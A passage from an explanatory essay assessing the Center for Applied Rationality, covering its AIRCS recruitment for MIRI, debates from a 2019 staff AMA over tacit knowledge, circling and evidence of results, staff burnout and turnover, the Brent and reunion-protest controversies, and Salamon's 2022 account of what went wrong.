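The value of this recruitment depended heavily on how MIRI's research turned out, and most of that research was unpublished. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, told donors in the 2019 appeal that progress had been steady but slower than expected, and that he had hoped for more exciting results by then. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that its leaders had lost hope in the research directions it had started in 2017 and that these would no longer be its main focus. By 2024, it had turned mainly to policy and public communication, arguing for an international halt to developing AI smarter than people.

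This weakens the case for AIRCS as a supplier of staff to MIRI much more than the case for AIRCS as a way into the field, because researchers can take what they have learned to another employer, and some graduates had never gone to MIRI.

The pandemic stopped most of CFAR's public work in 2020, and the AIRCS workshops did not resume after vaccines arrived. In the October 2021 discussion, a CFAR staff member said this was mainly because MIRI had ended the research programmes it was hiring for, so it no longer had its reason to sponsor the workshops. The staff member still wanted to run something similar but less tied to MIRI, if other groups would help with the direct costs or send researchers to take part.

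## What did staff and critics say about the teaching and the organisation?

CFAR could have taught people badly even if it brought them into alignment research. Ben Pace raised a version of this worry in the question that drew the most discussion in Salamon's thread, asking in effect whether CFAR had given up on building knowledge that other people could check and use.

### Pace's question

Pace valued LessWrong because its members shared a way of reasoning and could build on one another's ideas. He guessed that at least a quarter of the people at recent CFAR events had not read the Sequences. He thought many of them felt no need to turn what they learned about themselves into explicit claims, and that in five years they would have nothing to add to the community's knowledge. He compared CFAR to Apple, which learns a lot about its business but keeps most of it secret, whereas scientists race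 to publish.

Pace's example was the co-founder Valentine Smith, who had written on LessWrong that he had experienced enlightenment. When Oliver Habryka asked for evidence that a third party could verify, Pace thought Smith did not seem to see why anyone would want it. Another commenter thought Smith had misunderstood Habryka. Pace was troubled that there had not been more pushback within CFAR's culture. Duncan Sabien replied that some of the staff had pushed back, and that they had argued about it for quite a while.

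Salamon called this her favourite question so far and said CFAR already intended to move in the direction Pace wanted. Pace had also wondered whether all the staff had read the Sequences. Five had read them and felt deeply shaped by them, two had read about a third, and two had read little of them.

Adam Scholl answered that CFAR helped to "create scientists" more than it did science. He argued that improving a culture means exploring its blind spots, which often won't look like anything the culture normally does. According to another reply, CFAR mainly wanted to educate people who would go on to produce explicit knowledge, rather than have its staff publish it themselves. One commenter pointed to a series of LessWrong essays that its writer would probably not have started without CFAR's mentorship training. The series is a direct counterexample to Pace's prediction, but it is only one case.

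Pace found Scholl's answer helpful but not sufficient. He did not ask for randomised trials, and he thought researchers could reasonably spend years on ideas they couldn't yet justify to outsiders. But he wanted them to eventually produce something others could build on, and suggested about five years as a first limit. CFAR was then almost eight years old. Pace still thought donors should fund it, because he believed it had greatly helped him and others working on existential risk.

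### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Salamon based her own answer on a distinction that CFAR had been teaching at AIRCS for about a year. She used "explicit knowledge" for claims that people can state, check piece by piece and pass on in words, and "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that helps someone act well but can't be fully expressed. "Amy knows how to ride a bicycle" is explicit, and anyone can check it by watching her. Amy's knowledge of how to keep her balance is tacit. She can't give Bob the ability by talking to him, and she can't tell by inspecting her own movements which ones keep her upright and which are superstition.

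Research needs both explicit and tacit knowledge. Mathematicians' knowledge of which theorems have valid proofs is explicit, while their sense of which theorems are worth proving is mostly tacit. The AIRCS class was meant to prevent two mistakes. Some participants dismissed hunches altogether, which can stop research at an early stage. Others treated a hunch, such as the feeling that the future can't be that weird, as though someone had tested it.

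This distinction is useful, but it counts against CFAR. Most of what the staff believed about their techniques came from experience they could not lay out for others to check. By Salamon's definition, those beliefs were closer to hunches than to knowledge, which was more or less Pace's complaint.

### The dispute over circling

Circling, in which people report what they notice about one another, was the technique that worried readers most. In 2017 CFAR's staff spent about 20 hours of meeting time on it, and most of them went on a retreat with about 50 more hours of it. Scholl explained that many promising people around CFAR seemed bad at sensing what the person they were talking to felt. Scholl thought this skill mattered for research because early intuitions, such as which question is worth pursuing, are often hard to put into words, and a collaborator who can pick up on them learns more.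 By 2019 CFAR did much less circling. Scholl conceded that CFAR had employed a few people who seemed to like circling for its own sake and sometimes discussed it in ways that struck Scholl as unhealthy.

Said Achmiz, a software designer and persistent critic in Salamon's thread, asked why anyone should regard circlers as experts. Eli Tyre replied that he looks at the feedback a practice gives. To get better at judging what other people feel, someone would need to guess and quickly find out whether they were right. Circling seems to allow this. One person says "I have a story that you're feeling defensive", and the other says no, the feeling is more like righteousness. Tyre thought someone who did this for 5,000 hours could plausibly become very good at judging feelings. Energy healing, by contrast, mostly gives no such feedback.

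Achmiz doubted that the feedback was reliable, since people may misreport their feelings, and that a skill learned in a circle would carry over to ordinary life. His main objection was that Tyre had given reasons to expect circling to produce a skill, then called experienced circlers masters of it without checking whether they had it.

Tyre largely accepted this. He said he used feedback loops to decide which practices to look into, but could not use them to confirm that a practice worked. His other evidence was that people he trusted liked circling, and that he had twice noticed something unusual about a stranger who turned out to have done a lot of it. He agreed that this was much weaker than a large result that outsiders could verify. He had done about 1,000 hours of circling retreats and had become better at connecting with some people, but thought he had also damaged something psychologically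 that took six months to repair.

Another reader proposed a test in which two people who disagree, say about MIRI's approach to AI, would circle together and then each try to state the other's view well enough to pass as someone who held it. For comparison, other pairs would discuss the disagreement in the ordinary way or do nothing. The experiment would have taken few resources, but nobody in the thread reported having run one like it. So Achmiz was right on the central point. Tyre's heuristic more easily justifies spending an afternoon exploring circling than spending 70 hours of staff time on it.

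### The carpenter's cabinet

A similar argument began with a question about CFAR's venue. Scholl recommended particular kinds of light bulb and lampshade, and a reader asked what tests supported such specific advice. There had been no formal tests. An instructor then explained that most of what CFAR knew was "trade knowledge", which people build up by trial and error, as a carpenter does. A carpenter might sort knots in wood into three kinds, and a botanist would sort them differently, but this wouldn't matter as long as the furniture came out well.

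The instructor concluded from the comparison that a trade can settle on one way of working and never discover a better one. The instructor also said that a trade's skills are hard to teach in writing, which was partly why CFAR had been slow to publish its handbook.

One reader replied that a carpenter can point to a cabinet. Someone who knows nothing about carpentry can see whether its doors close, whereas CFAR had trouble producing anything comparable. This seems decisive to sceptics, and it is hard to answer on CFAR's behalf.

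The career figures are the closest CFAR came to showing concrete results, but they measure recruitment more than reasoning. *Center for Applied Rationality*, an encyclopedia article, mentions a CFAR survey in which workshops appeared to reduce participants' neuroticism and increase their sense of being effective. Those results concern how people see themselves, so a sceptic would still want evidence of what participants could do.

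### How staff rated their own results

A reader asked whether CFAR used its own techniques and, if so, why it wasn't rich. Luke Raskopf answered with small personal examples. He kept believing he could swim at the YMCA in under an hour, although it always took longer, so he began writing down when he arrived and left. Over two months, his average visit got about 15 minutes shorter.

Scholl claimed that CFAR had had a "surprisingly large (and surprisingly good)" effect on AI safety for its budget and size. Scholl strongly suspected that the techniques had helped, but wasn't sure what evidence could show this to an outsider.

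A colleague was less impressed than Scholl, saying that CFAR's progress looked "small and slow" relative to its goals and that it often seemed disorganised and bad at getting the people it most needed. But the colleague also thought CFAR had done impressively well given how hard its problem was, and that it would not function at all without its own techniques. These judgements are compatible with Scholl's, because Scholl compared CFAR's results with its resources and the colleague compared them with its ambitions.

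The harshest answer came from someone who had run CFAR's instructor training, who wrote it during the AMA but posted it only years later. This person thought that individual staff used the techniques but that CFAR as an institution mostly didn't. It had no system for tracking predictions. The writer knew of no strategic decision that had involved a numerical estimate, and of no occasion when the whole group had used anything like murphyjitsu on a project. The writer attributed about 10% of the gap to the tools working less well than CFAR believed, 30% to the difficulty of building such an organisation, and 60% to CFAR not really trying.

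In the thread, staff didn't answer three of the most pointed questions: what CFAR considered its biggest mistake, what it considered its biggest win, and what specific steps it was taking to avoid becoming a cult. They also left many harmless questions unanswered, so they may not have been avoiding these. The cult question still deserved an answer, since CFAR ran intense residential workshops that changed how people thought. Salamon came closest to answering it when she wished for a separate society in the Bay Area whose members would agree on basic rules of conduct and vote on whom to exclude. She thought the local community was too divided to trust any small committee with that job.

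### Turnover and burnout

When asked why so many early employees had left, a staff member reported that the median stay at CFAR was 2.2 years, compared with 4.2 years for American workers. Seven people, or 32%, had left within their first year.

As another commenter pointed out, the American figure measures how long people have been in their current jobs so far. If everyone kept a job for 40 years, the survey would give a median of 20. This makes jobs look shorter than they turn out to be, but such surveys also over-represent long jobs. Suppose one desk in an office has had the same occupant for ten years, while the next has had a new one every year. A survey on any day would count one long job and one short one, although ten of the eleven jobs lasted only a year. CFAR's turnover may well have been high, but comparing the two medians can't show that. A fair comparison would follow everyone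 hired by similar organisations from their first day to their last.

The reasons staff gave for leaving are better evidence of a problem. CFAR reported that five of the 13 long-term employees who had left by the end of 2019 cited burnout as a substantial reason. Staff spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they worked nearly every waking hour. When a reader suggested hiring more people to handle logistics, a former employee replied that a shortage of logistics staff had little to do with the burnout. That employee had taken over from a burnt-out colleague and had also left fairly burnt out.

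Salamon took some of the blame. She didn't think she had been easy to work with, and she had often followed intuitions she couldn't explain to the people around her. CFAR had also deliberately hired people with very different outlooks, which made it a fertile but difficult place to work. She had expected early on that many staff would become more capable and leave, but she had not foreseen that spending too many weeks a year in workshops might harm them. People who change how they think need ordinary life to test whether the changes work, and they can return to it after a four-day workshop but not during months of workshops.

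She applied the same reasoning to MSFP, which lasted two to three weeks. She said it had produced good research staff, but that "most of our least stable people" had also come out of it. She gave no numbers, and the programme may have attracted people who were already vulnerable. Because of this concern, CFAR planned to replace MSFP with several shorter workshops in 2020.

High turnover is especially damaging when knowledge is tacit, because the knowledge leaves with the people who have it. A staff member admitted that CFAR had lost some research this way, but was not very worried, since people at a teaching organisation are used to passing on what they know.

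### Brent and the reunion protest

CFAR held no 2018 fundraiser because of a controversy over its dealings with a man its progress report calls only Brent. In a passage added to the report on 29 December 2019, after publication, CFAR wrote that it had spent significant time investigating its mistakes before it reformed its policies. A staff member later said the investigation had taken two people, one of them Salamon, hundreds of hours.

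In November 2019 four people protested at CFAR's alumni reunion. Dan Keys said that three of them had attended a CFAR workshop, and that CFAR had banned two of them before the reunion because of "concerning things they've done". He called most of their complaints about CFAR false or hard to follow, and said other people were looking into them. The moderator who removed two protesters' comments from the thread wrote that both had been arrested on charges including false imprisonment, and gave their aggressive behaviour as the reason for the ban. The group around them later became known as the "Zizians".

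### What became of the plans for 2020

CFAR published its workshop handbook, as promised. Staff had previously feared that readers would learn a weak version of a technique and then dismiss the real one. The name change seems not to have happened, since MIRI still lists Salamon as president of the Center for Applied Rationality. It is unclear whether the outside advisory board ever met, whether CFAR hired anyone to help Keys with data, or whether staff took the month-long sabbaticals meant to relieve burnout and give them time to read the Sequences. The pandemic would have disrupted all of these plans.

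In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published a critical account of her time at and around MIRI and CFAR, prompted by Zoe Curzi's description of Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation interested in psychology. A CFAR staff member replied that neither MIRI nor CFAR had controlled its reputation in anything like the way Curzi described. They said that CFAR had not made staff sign agreements not to criticise it and that, in their experience, staff criticised it more often than they praised it. Staff criticised CFAR freely in the AMA, which supports this reply but does not show that working in or near the organisation was good for people.

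### Salamon's explanation in 2022

In *Comment reply*, a June 2022 post she labelled as personal guesswork, Salamon gave her own account of what had gone wrong. She still thought the mainline workshops had done many people real good, partly by introducing them to one another. But CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helped with hard problems such as AI risk.

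Her main explanation was that CFAR got weak feedback from the outside world. It kept a class if the staff found it convincing and if students liked it and seemed changed by it. It rarely found out whether the class helped anyone make lasting progress on a practical problem, because checking was slow and often unrewarding. Concern about AI did not solve this problem. Nobody could quickly tell whether a technique was making AI safer, but staff could easily see whether it made people more likely to take up AI safety work.

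Salamon's example was internal double crux, a technique she had developed in which people hold a conversation between conflicting parts of their own minds. She had modelled it on how mathematicians read a proof, accepting each step and then asking themselves why the theorem has to be true. CFAR ran many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk was real. She came to think that it was prominent at AIRCS and MSFP largely because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously.

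She described a man she called Bob, who had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After a session of internal double crux he felt much less worried and went back to the work, but he burnt out again about a year later. She knew of several similar cases and concluded that people often used the technique to talk themselves into what they already wanted to believe.

This closely resembles the biased choice of methods that the lawyer warned of in 2016. Salamon wrote that she had sincerely tried to improve people's reasoning, not to persuade them. If her account is right, her good intentions did not prevent the bias, because the results she could see looked better when people were persuaded.

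Salamon made an exception for some of the work with MIRI's researchers, where a technique could gain credibility by helping someone with a concrete research problem. One commenter thought the post focused too much on CFAR's internal failings, when CFAR's aim had been so ambitious that it was likely to fall short in some way whatever the staff did. By then, Salamon was experimenting with small workshops in which participants studied or built things in the outside world and spent less time trying to change their own habits of mind.
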